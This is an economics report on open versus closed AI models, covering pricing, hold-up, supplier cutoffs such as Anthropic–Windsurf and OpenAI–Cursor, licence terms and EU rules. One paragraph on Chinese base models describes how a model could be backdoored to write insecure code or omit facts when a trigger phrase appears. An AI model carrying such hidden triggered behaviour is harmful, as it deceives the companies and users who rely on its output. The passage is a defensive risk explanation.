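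The figures in the last two rows assume that the application companies keep renting the closed model. If they switched to the open one, they and their customers would be exactly as well off, and only the provider would lose. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) also argues that a credible alternative limits what a closed provider can charge, even if the alternative has no market share. Patience (2026) agrees in *Edition 15* of his newsletter that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

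Firms can avoid double marginalisation without merging if the provider charges a fixed fee and sells each task at cost. At $10 per task, the application company would charge $55 and earn $2.025 million a month before the fee. Without an open model, the provider could take almost all of that as its fee. If the application company could earn $1.6 million a month by using an open model instead, the fee could be no more than $425,000. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge enterprises for usage on top of a subscription, according to Constantin. This also combines a fixed fee with a charge for usage, but it removes the double margin only if the usage price is close to cost.

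### Hold-up

Once a company has built its product around one supplier, the supplier can raise the price, knowing that the company can't recover what it spent. This risk is called hold-up, and fear of it can stop the company from investing in the first place.

Suppose the provider promises to charge $40 per task. The application company would then earn $900,000 a month. Adapting its product to this model costs the equivalent of $700,000 a month, so the company expects to make $200,000 a month. After the company spends the money, the provider raises the price to $55. The company then earns $506,000 a month, which is better than closing down, so it pays the higher price and loses $194,000 a month once the adaptation cost is included. If it had foreseen the increase, it would not have built the product, and the provider would have earned nothing.

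A long fixed-price contract would help, but neither side knows what models will cost or be able to do in two years. An open model that works in the same product also helps, because the company can switch to it if the provider raises the price. This protection is weaker if much of the $700,000 was spent on work that fits only one model. A company that fine-tunes through a closed provider's service is especially exposed, since it can't take the tuned model elsewhere.

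### When the closed model is better

Open models are rarely equal to the best closed ones on every task. Suppose customers will pay d dollars more for a task done by the closed model, so that demand for it is Q = 100 + d − P. The application company earns 1,600 with the open model and ((100 + d − w)/2)² with the closed one. The two are equal when

w = 20 + d

The provider can therefore charge for its whole advantage. If d is 10, it charges $30, the application company charges $70 and sales stay at 40,000 tasks. The application company still earns $1.6 million a month whatever d is, while the provider earns $800,000 at d = 10 and $1.6 million at d = 30. Once d reaches 70, the open model no longer limits the price, because the provider would not want to charge more than 20 + d anyway.

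Fine-tuning reduces this advantage. Suppose d is 30 and training makes the open model worth $20 more per task. The most the provider can charge then falls from $50 to $30. The application company's profit rises from $1.6 million to $2.5 million a month, even if it keeps renting and never runs its own model for a customer.

The provider also has to believe that the company would switch. In the example with two equally good models, suppose the open one needs training that costs $400,000 for each month of its useful life. Before training, the company would gain by switching only if its profit with the closed model fell below $1.2 million, so the provider can charge up to $30.72. Once the company has paid for training, it would switch at any price above $20. A trained model therefore gives the company more bargaining power than a plan to train one, but the lower price lasts only as long as the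 trained model stays competitive.

### Formal models of providers and specialists

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) studies a provider that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. The two firms first agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then decides how good to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Revenue equals the final quality, and each firm pays its own costs, which rise with the square of the improvement it makes.

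Even a provider that could dictate how revenue is split would sometimes leave the specialist a share. If improvements cost the specialist half as much as they cost the provider, the provider does best by taking two-thirds. Taking everything would leave the specialist no reason to improve the model, and total revenue would fall. With several specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that each one invests in the model, sells it without improving it, or stays out. Harvey is in the first group, and a company that sells an untuned model in its own harness is close to the second.

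Laufer and colleagues mostly assume that both firms get nothing if they fail to agree. With an open model, the specialist can instead build on the open base and keep all the revenue. In the example above, a two-thirds share for the provider leaves the specialist a profit of 0.17. By the same cost formula, the specialist would earn 0.5 on its own even if the open base had zero quality. The specialist might therefore refuse a split that would look generous if it had no alternative. The model also assumes that the firms agree on the split before either invests and cannot reopen the agreement, which rules out hold-up.

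In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) let a provider choose how open to make its AI model, which a specialist company then adapts. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist but reduces the revenue the provider can share. Without regulation, the provider tends to keep a strong model closed, because it earns enough without much help from a specialist. The provider may partly open a weak model to attract a specialist who will improve it. This matches how Google, for example, has released smaller open models and kept its best ones closed. But the analysis includes only one provider, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival's release forces the provider's price down.

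A rival does appear in Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. An established provider sets a fee and a level of openness, which includes documentation and tools as well as weights. An application company adapts the model and learns from using it. A cheaper rival then arrives, and the company stays with its first provider if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Here Q₁ is how much the product was used before the rival arrived, and k is how much that experience helps in adapting the same provider's next model. Openness, η₁, helps the rival, because published tools and information also make the rival's model easier to adopt. The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's numerical settings, with a fee of either 0.5 or 2.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

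| Value of experience (k) | First fee | Openness | Whose model the company uses later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | The rival's |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | The first provider's |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | The first provider's |

If the experience a customer builds up is worth little, the provider charges a high fee until the customer leaves. If it is worth more, the provider restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the provider cuts its fee so that the customer builds up more experience. A low price can therefore be a way to make a customer dependent rather than a sign that competition has weakened the provider.

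In an extension, Xu and colleagues find that providers have more trouble keeping customers whose experience carries over to other models. An application company can make its experience easier to transfer by keeping its own tasks, graders and logs, which work with any model. The paper assumes, though, that the two providers' models are equally capable and that the rival's fee is fixed at the low level. It also assumes that the application company considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt a model, so the company would never train one as a bargaining threat.

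*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models one provider and two competing application companies. Both companies fine-tune the provider's model on the provider's computers, and the provider keeps the weights. As computing gets cheaper, the provider's profit and customers' gains rise, but the application companies' profits may fall. The paper cites Harvey and Thomson Reuters as application companies that fine-tune OpenAI's models. Both have since trained open models instead, which lets them buy computing from competing hosts, so more of the saving from cheaper chips could go to them or their customers.

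### Anthropic and Windsurf

In June 2025, the coding company Windsurf lost nearly all of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf, now part of Cognition, said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. It couldn't find enough capacity at other hosts, so it removed the models from its free plan and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Customers with their own Anthropic accounts could still use Claude.

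Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. According to The American Bazaar, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic was prioritising "sustainable partnerships". Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time.

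Ramzanali and Rajan see another possible motive. Anthropic had launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, that February, so it was also cutting off a competitor. They compare the power to cut off access to a "kill switch" and propose a law to stop model providers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality, whether between similar customers or in favour of their own products.

Later events fit Anthropic's explanation somewhat better. The sale to OpenAI fell through and Cognition bought Windsurf instead. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Cognition's agent, Devin, also competes with Claude Code, so competition in coding alone did not stop Anthropic from supplying the company. The damage to Windsurf was much the same whatever the reason, however. Its first substitute was another closed model, Gemini, which suggests that several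 closed suppliers were more useful in an emergency in 2025 than open weights.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI gave Cursor much longer notice. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November. It also refused to supply its next model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. It said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

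Distillation was central to the xAI complaint. A supplier that suspects a customer of training a competing model on its outputs has a reason to stop selling to that customer, whatever the income from the contract. But OpenAI and SpaceX are also direct competitors, and The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

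Cursor was in a stronger position than Windsurf had been, because it could fall back on Composer and Grok 4.5. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, and some customers may already have moved away from OpenAI's models after the August notice. Cursor's customers could still choose OpenAI's models at the end of November, more than two weeks after the proposed cutoff date.

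Anthropic continued to supply Cursor. IDC (2026) suggests that one reason may be Anthropic's wider relationship with Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, including access to computing power. If so, the new owner gave Cursor protection that few application companies have, because a supplier is less likely to cut off a firm it also depends on.

European law offers little help in such cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that the European Union's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. A model provider can also refuse to serve particular customers of an application company. In an earlier case cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor.

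By buying Cursor, SpaceX also removed the separate margins the two firms would otherwise each charge on Grok. Xu and colleagues find that such a merger can raise the firms' joint profit and benefit customers if experience with the provider's model is valuable enough. If it is not, the merged firm may lose more from giving up other companies' better models than it gains from merging. Cursor has avoided some of that loss by continuing to offer other companies' models.

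### When the supplier is also a competitor

A provider that sells its own agent can put pressure on an application company without cutting off its access to the model. In the pricing example, the provider would charge customers $55 per task for its agent, the same price it charged the application company for the model alone. An equally efficient application company could not match that price and make a profit. With the open model at $20, the company could undercut the provider and still earn up to $35 per task.

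Something similar may have happened in coding. According to The Decoder, Cursor estimated in early 2026 that a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could use about $5,000 of computing. If that is right, Cursor could not have offered the same use of rented Claude models for $200 without a heavy loss. It was already losing money on consumer subscriptions and relying on contracts with companies. Cursor competes with Anthropic, and its estimate probably describes very heavy users, so it is a poor guide to Anthropic's average cost. Even so, Cursor had good reason to want a model whose price Anthropic did not set.

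A model provider can compete in law without building a legal product, because a law firm can give its documents to a general model and ask for a memo. Companies such as Harvey therefore face competition from their own suppliers whenever a new general model comes out.

A provider could also give rival agents slower service or fewer features than its own. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this would pay. The provider wins some customers from its rivals but loses revenue from rivals that close or move to another supplier. It gains from giving them worse service if

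α × m × s × [(1 − s) + r] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

On the left, α is how much a finished product's quality depends on the model service, m is the profit margin on the provider's own agent, s is that agent's market share and r is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access to the model, ρ is the probability that a rival stays in the market, q is the quality of service it receives, and η is how strongly worse service affects rivals' decisions to leave.

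In an example with invented numbers, α = 0.5, m = 20, s = 0.3 and r = 0.1 make the left side 2.4, while p = 5, ρ = 0.8, q = 0.8 and η = 0.3 make the right side 1.5. Worse service is then profitable for the supplier. If a good open model makes rivals twice as ready to leave, η rises to 0.6 and the right side to 3, so worse service is no longer profitable. An open model can therefore improve the service a company gets from its closed supplier, as well as the price.

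Besanson offers a theory of incentives, not evidence that any provider has slowed down its rivals. The theory assumes a single provider, and Besanson notes that software for switching between models weakens the effect. He rates Anthropic's incentive to slow down rivals as low in consumer products but higher in coding agents for companies, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude.

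Open models give less protection when a provider withholds its best model. Besanson expects the provider's advantage in this case to last longer, because competition between ordinary models doesn't reduce it. OpenAI refused to supply Astra to Cursor, for example. Cursor could replace most of the models it was about to lose, but every open model at the time was weaker than Astra.

### Price cuts on closed models

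If open models limit what closed providers can charge, prices should fall most where open models are nearly as good. Prices in 2026 broadly fit this pattern. In March, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million new input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25. By December, OpenAI's cheaper current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost less than either and the same as the open Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, cost 60% more than Opus 4.6 had in March, even after recent price cuts.

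In the pricing example, d seems close to zero for Sol and large for Fable and Astra. But the matching prices don't show who followed whom. Kimi K3.1 Pro was itself a third cheaper than Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have been responding to closed competitors. Cheaper computing could also have lowered prices without any open models, as could competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that closed providers made measurable price cuts after each major open release. It also finds that a company's most expensive model can cost 200 times as much as its cheapest, a far larger gap than the difference in running costs. A provider can therefore cut the price of a small model to compete with open ones and still charge high prices for its best. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek had been the reference point for prices in China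 since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it.

Customers may not respond much to price alone. In its study of OpenRouter, a16z found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and concluded that closed providers could still charge high prices for important work. But this compares different models, and better models usually cost more, so it may understate how many customers would leave if one provider raised its price and nothing else changed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study of one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models did change with their relative prices and abilities.

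Customers have noticed lower costs, which speakers at an industry conference credited to both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI (The Information, *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*). So far the closed providers have made up for lower prices with more use. Patience reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that price pressure falls mainly on the model itself, so a provider that earns little from anything else could see its margins shrink before it has built other advantages.

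### Replacing the supplier or bargaining with it

A company that wanted only a better price might not need to train anything, because it could test an untuned open model on its own tasks and show its supplier the results. Spending millions of dollars on training suggests that a company intends to use the model, as Intercom and Decagon do.

For a very large customer, though, even a small discount could pay for the training. At August's revenue and June's gross margin, Harvey's direct costs would have been about $525 million a year. If most of that went to model providers, a 1% discount would save around $5 million, which is within the $3.4 million to $7.9 million estimated earlier for a project like Tenet. A company with a $5 million model bill would need a discount of roughly 70% to 160% to recover the same cost in a year, so to benefit it would have to replace much of its use of rented models.

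Public price cuts are a poor return on training a model, because competitors that never trained one benefit too. A company gains an advantage only if it gets a private discount, and such contracts are rarely public. Large customers probably have some power to negotiate discounts. Patience cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Losing either would be expensive for Anthropic, but the report does not show what discounts they received.

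Anthropic showed investors a slide about start-ups that build their own models, and reminded them that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to play down the threat from these start-ups. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has argued that closed models give their providers "immense leverage", and cited Windsurf as an example. Mensch also has an interest in the argument, because Mistral sells open models.

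Anthropic's statement about Harvey is plausible, given that Tenet still failed four in five tasks on Harvey's benchmark, but Anthropic could still lose a lot of business. Suppose Harvey moves its routine work to its own models and keeps Opus for the hardest fifth of its tasks. Harvey would have little power to bargain over those tasks because it has no good substitute for Opus, so Anthropic could charge a high price for them, but it would lose the income from the rest.

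Cursor has also used its own models as a cheaper option alongside rented ones. Because it had these models, OpenAI's notice did not threaten the whole product. That protection has some value even if the supplier never cuts the company off or lowers its price, but a second closed supplier can provide part of it at no training cost. The public evidence therefore mainly suggests that companies' own models replace rented ones on routine work. Bargaining may matter more for the few companies with very large model bills, but no one can measure this unless their contracts become public.

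## Why companies give model weights away, and on what terms

An application company that builds on an open model gets its base model for free, but it needs a better one every few months to keep up with closed models. Its savings and bargaining power therefore last only while other companies keep paying for training and releasing the weights. A single training run can cost anywhere from several million to hundreds of millions of dollars, which developers hope to earn back in other ways.

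### Nvidia and Amazon: selling what models run on

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with AI models and chips. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on AI. If it rents a closed model from a provider with a 60% gross margin, $400,000 goes to chips and other running costs. If it uses a free model through a host with a 20% margin, $800,000 goes to those costs. (Both margins are hypothetical.) The customer gets twice as much computing for the same money, and the chip maker sells up to twice as much.

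Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor, according to its chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch. These users all need computers too, and small buyers have less power to negotiate chip prices than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

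This motive should last as long as Nvidia sells chips, but it does not require Nvidia to match the best closed models. Closed providers also buy Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has some reason not to take too much of their business.

Amazon rents out computers, so it can earn money whenever a customer runs Ergo on them. But a customer who switches to Ergo from another company's model that already runs on Amazon's computers may bring in little new revenue. It is too early to tell how much business Ergo will attract.

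### Meta: weakening rivals

An open model as good as a closed provider's can more than halve that provider's profit, as in the earlier pricing example. A company that competes with the provider in other markets might think reducing its rival's profit is worth the cost of training the model, even if it earns nothing from the model itself. Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing models did not hurt Meta's revenue, because selling access to them was not its business.

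The argument that Meta gives weights away to push prices down is weaker now that it has a closed model of its own, because it gains less from low prices as it earns more from closed models. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which competes with rivals' cheaper models, but kept the more capable Muse Wonder closed so that it can still charge for its best model.

### Moonshot and Mistral: winning paying users

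A less well-known developer can use free weights as advertising. Anyone can test Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, but its weights take up 1.56 terabytes and few companies have suitable machines, so many of those who like the model will pay Moonshot to run it. Moonshot also gave its own service a head start by launching K3 there on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights.

Giving model weights away seems to work commercially. TechNode (2026) reported in February that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had brought in more revenue in 20 days than the company earned in all of 2025, and that foreign revenue had overtaken domestic revenue. By May, Moonshot's recurring revenue exceeded $200 million a year, according to a statement from its financial adviser cited by Fortune (2026).

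Moonshot still depends heavily on investors. It raised $2 billion in May, equal to about ten years' revenue at that rate, and was valued at over $20 billion. Its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. The figures do not show whether Moonshot makes a profit, but investors are clearly paying for much of the training, and they could decide it should charge more or publish less.

Mistral also sells its models as a service while publishing the weights of some of them. Its chief executive argues that the company can protect customers against a supplier cutting them off.

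### DeepSeek's price rise

DeepSeek was long the cheapest of the well-known developers. In August 2026 it released the official version of V4-Pro and, according to DeepSeek (2026), began charging different prices for peak and off-peak use on 16 August. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) puts the largest increase at 1,100%, which makes repeated input twelve times its old price.

The table shows V4-Pro's prices per million tokens and what the two tasks priced earlier would cost at those prices. Caixin's yuan prices are converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

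| Period | New input | Repeated input | Output | Kettle refund | Long coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 August | $0.44 | $0.004 | $0.87 | 1.0 cents | $0.16 |
| After, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | 1.7 cents | $0.51 |
| After, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 3.3 cents | $1.01 |

At peak times, the refund costs about three times as much as before and the coding task over six times as much, because long tasks consist mostly of repeated text. Even so, the coding task costs less than half what it would on GPT-6.2 Sol at December prices.

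The peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. In New York in August, that was 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., so an American company that works in the daytime pays the off-peak price. European companies pay the peak price for much of the morning.

The increase partly reversed an earlier discount. Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026) reports that DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, cut the price by 75% as a promotion, and announced in May that the cut would be permanent. The new peak price is 14% above the launch price, and the off-peak price is 43% below it.

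DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that demand for computing was outpacing supply. A shortage of computing power would also explain why DeepSeek charges most when Chinese offices are busy. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) describes the price rise as a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. OpenAI had cut its own prices shortly before, so competition alone would have pushed DeepSeek's prices down.

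DeepSeek's prices apply only to its own service. Other hosts can run the published V4 weights, and customers can switch to a cheaper host. Publishing weights therefore limits how far a developer can raise its price, but it can't keep the price below what hosts pay for chips. An application company that based its plans on 87 cents was relying on a promotional price.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

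On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. It plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this release with earlier Qwen flagships. But PyTorchKR notes that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with public weights, so Alibaba may have made one exception and then gone back to keeping the weights of its Max models closed.

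The companies described in earlier sections would have lost little by being unable to build on Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, because the Qwen models they trained were all far smaller. A company that wants the largest Qwen model as a base has to stay with Qwen3.8-Max and misses later improvements. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Part of that saving came from lower prices, which Alibaba sets, and part came from the new model using 24% to 35% fewer tokens.

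### What the Kimi licences require

Developers can also publish weights and restrict what others do with them. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, the base for Cursor's Composer 2, under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. According to the text quoted on Hacker News, companies had to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot had set the same condition for Kimi K2. Cursor, which did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2, had a separate commercial licence through Fireworks.

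The licence for Kimi K3 keeps the naming rule and adds a restriction on what Moonshot AI calls "Model as a Service". This means giving a third party access to the model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that allows "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if two things are true:

- The company or one of its affiliates runs such a service.
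- Their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months in a row.

The $20 million includes revenue unrelated to K3 or AI. Once a company meets both conditions, it needs the agreement for all its commercial products, including those that would be exempt on their own.

A company that sells only a finished agent does not normally count as a model service. The licence exempts products for end users in which the model is "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". It also exempts companies that only pass requests to models hosted by others, as OpenRouter does. The table applies the rules to invented companies that run K3 on their own or rented chips.

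| Company | Separate agreement | Must display "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a refund agent, $5 million a year | No | No |
| Sells one legal agent, $350 million a year | No | Yes |
| The same legal company, if it also sells direct access to its tuned model | Yes | Yes |
| Hosts models for developers, $50 million a year | Yes | No |
| Uses K3 only for its own staff's work | No | No |

The Next Web compares Harvey's revenue of over $350 million a year with the $20 million threshold. Harvey's legal agent seems to fall under the exemption for finished products, so it probably needs no separate agreement. The naming rule is more relevant. Harvey's revenue is about $29 million a month, and it would have to display "Kimi K3" if most of that came from one product that uses Tenet.

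Neither requirement applies to a company that uses K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", so a company's obligations can depend on whether Moonshot has certified its host.

Two kinds of agent business are harder to classify. Some law firms want Harvey to train models on the firms' own methods. If a firm chose the training examples, it might have meaningful control over the training data, which could make Harvey a provider of fine-tuning. The rule on affiliates could also affect a company that is taken over. Cursor, for example, now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI business sells access to Grok. If Cursor built a new model on K3 and ran it itself, it would probably need Moonshot's agreement, which it might not have needed as an independent company.

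The exemption for internal use doesn't apply if the company makes the model's outputs available to third parties, so a bank that used K3 to draft letters to its customers could lose it. The bank still wouldn't need a separate agreement unless it ran a model service, but the naming rule might apply to the product the letters are about.

The licence mainly affects hosts. Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026, *27th July 2026*) found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter. Most matched Moonshot's prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens. At K3's prices, the long coding task averages 39 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis put the running cost at 10 to 14 cents on cheap chips, though it may have counted repeated tokens differently.

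Competition between hosts would normally reduce a gap of that size. Moonshot's agreements might keep prices up or give it a share of the hosts' revenue, but their terms are private. Hosts may also have copied Moonshot's prices at launch. If the agreements do keep prices up, an application company can get the full benefit of free weights only by running the model itself, which requires a large volume of work.

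Other developers have set stricter terms. According to BestHub, MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, including fine-tuned versions. An application company therefore has to read the licence for every new base model, even one from the same developer.

### The risks of a Chinese base

Harvey, Cursor and Thomson Reuters all built on Chinese models, which carries political risk, partly because of a dispute over distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

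Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, better protection of closed models would slow the supply of open base models. American companies also train on output from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, according to Fortune, and Kimi's licence does not forbid this.

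A company that downloads K3 has not itself broken OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms, but it could suffer if the US government acted against Moonshot. Interconnected was already warning of a possible US ban when the K3 weights came out. The US government considered banning Chinese models but decided against it. A future ban on dealing with Moonshot would probably affect hosts first, because K3's licence makes them depend on a contract with Moonshot. An application company that ran its own copy could keep using it for a while, unless the ban also covered use of the weights.

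The most common security worry is that customers' data will reach China. That can happen if a company uses Moonshot's own service. But a company that downloads the weights can run the model without contacting Moonshot, and neither the weights nor a LoRA add-on can send data anywhere on their own. The company can also set its harness to block connections to unknown addresses.

The software that comes with a model needs checking separately from the weights. Moonshot publishes K3's weights in Safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and cannot run as a program. But one set of loading instructions on K3's Hugging Face page turns on a setting that lets the computer run code supplied with the model. A company can read that code before running it, or use software such as vLLM, whose instructions on the same page do not include the setting.

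Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. A developer could train a model to work normally until its input contains a certain phrase, and then write insecure code or leave out a fact. Nobody can find this by reading the model's trillions of weights, and tests catch it only if they include the phrase. Closed models carry a similar risk, but customers may trust an American supplier more or find it easier to sue. Further training can remove some unwanted behaviour, as when Thomson Reuters made its Qwen model more politically neutral, but it offers less assurance against behaviour that no one has found.

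Customers also set their own rules about which models they will accept. AT&T, for example, is cautious about DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and The Next Web asks whether law firms will accept a Chinese base for confidential client work. An application company with such customers could start from an American or European model instead, but one such model, Ergo, was about four months further behind the best closed models at release, on Raschka's measure, than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. The company could also keep a rented model for the customers who object, but it would then spread the cost of training over fewer tasks.

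### When a modifier becomes the provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it was trained and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. A company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. According to The Next Web, the European Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is about a third of the compute used to train the original model.

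Let C be the compute used to train the original model. A modifier reaches the marker when it adds C/3, at which point its share of the total is

(C/3) ÷ (C + C/3) = 25%

The table applies this to three projects. The figure for the refund company assumes the small fine-tuning job described earlier, which uses 300 million tokens, and a base model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 was.

| Project | Added compute as a share of the original | Passes the marker |
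|---|---|---|
| Refund company's fine-tuning | 0.002% | No |
| Tenet | Probably under 20% | Probably not |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Yes |

The Next Web expects Tenet to fall well below the marker. It probably does, though the margin may not be huge. Harvey used an estimated 216,000 chip-hours, while pre-training Kimi K2 took 3.3 million on older chips. If each of Harvey's chips did three times as much work per hour, Tenet would have used about a fifth of K2's pre-training compute. But Tenet is based on K3, which is much larger and probably took several times more compute than K2, so the true share should be lower.

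Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own work, which puts the model at about 17 times the marker. Cursor may count some compute that the Commission would leave out, such as that used to generate practice tasks. But even if only a tenth of Cursor's share counted, the added compute would be 57% of the original model's, still above the marker.

Cursor would therefore probably count as the provider of Composer 2.5 in the EU, although the marker is only indicative. The Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, so Cursor would have to document its own training data but not Moonshot's. Harvey would avoid these duties, but its European customers would have to rely on Moonshot's documentation of the base model.

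A successful company that keeps training the same base will eventually pass the threshold and take on new legal duties if the Commission adds up all the rounds of training. If the company switches to a new base every six months, the count restarts from zero each time.

### Nvidia, Stripe and the routes to open models

Most developers find open models through a few websites, and larger firms have begun to buy these sites. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site and that it holds more than 3 million models.

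Nvidia would then own the main place to download models that compete with its Nemotron family or run on other companies' chips. It could favour its own products without removing anything from the site. The page for Kimi K3, for example, gives ready-made commands for several programs and services that run the model. If such a page listed services that use Nvidia chips first, or if the site's software ran best on those chips, many developers would probably accept the default.

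Huang has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is investigating whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials were already investigating Nvidia's other deals and how it sells chips. Nvidia is also in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, which makes open models, so it could soon have a larger stake in which models developers choose.

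In August, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which handles live requests to models rather than downloads. Stripe did not disclose the price, but Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. OpenRouter connects customers to over 400 models from more than 80 providers, according to Stripe, and can choose a model for each request based on difficulty, price, speed and reliability.

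Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* points out that this choice affects which providers get work. Stripe also handles payments for model providers, so it could have a reason to send requests to providers that are its customers. OpenRouter's chief executive describes the service as a "neutral layer", and Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter plans to run independently and choose models in users' interest. Stripe has no model of its own to promote, so it has less to gain from favouritism than Nvidia does.

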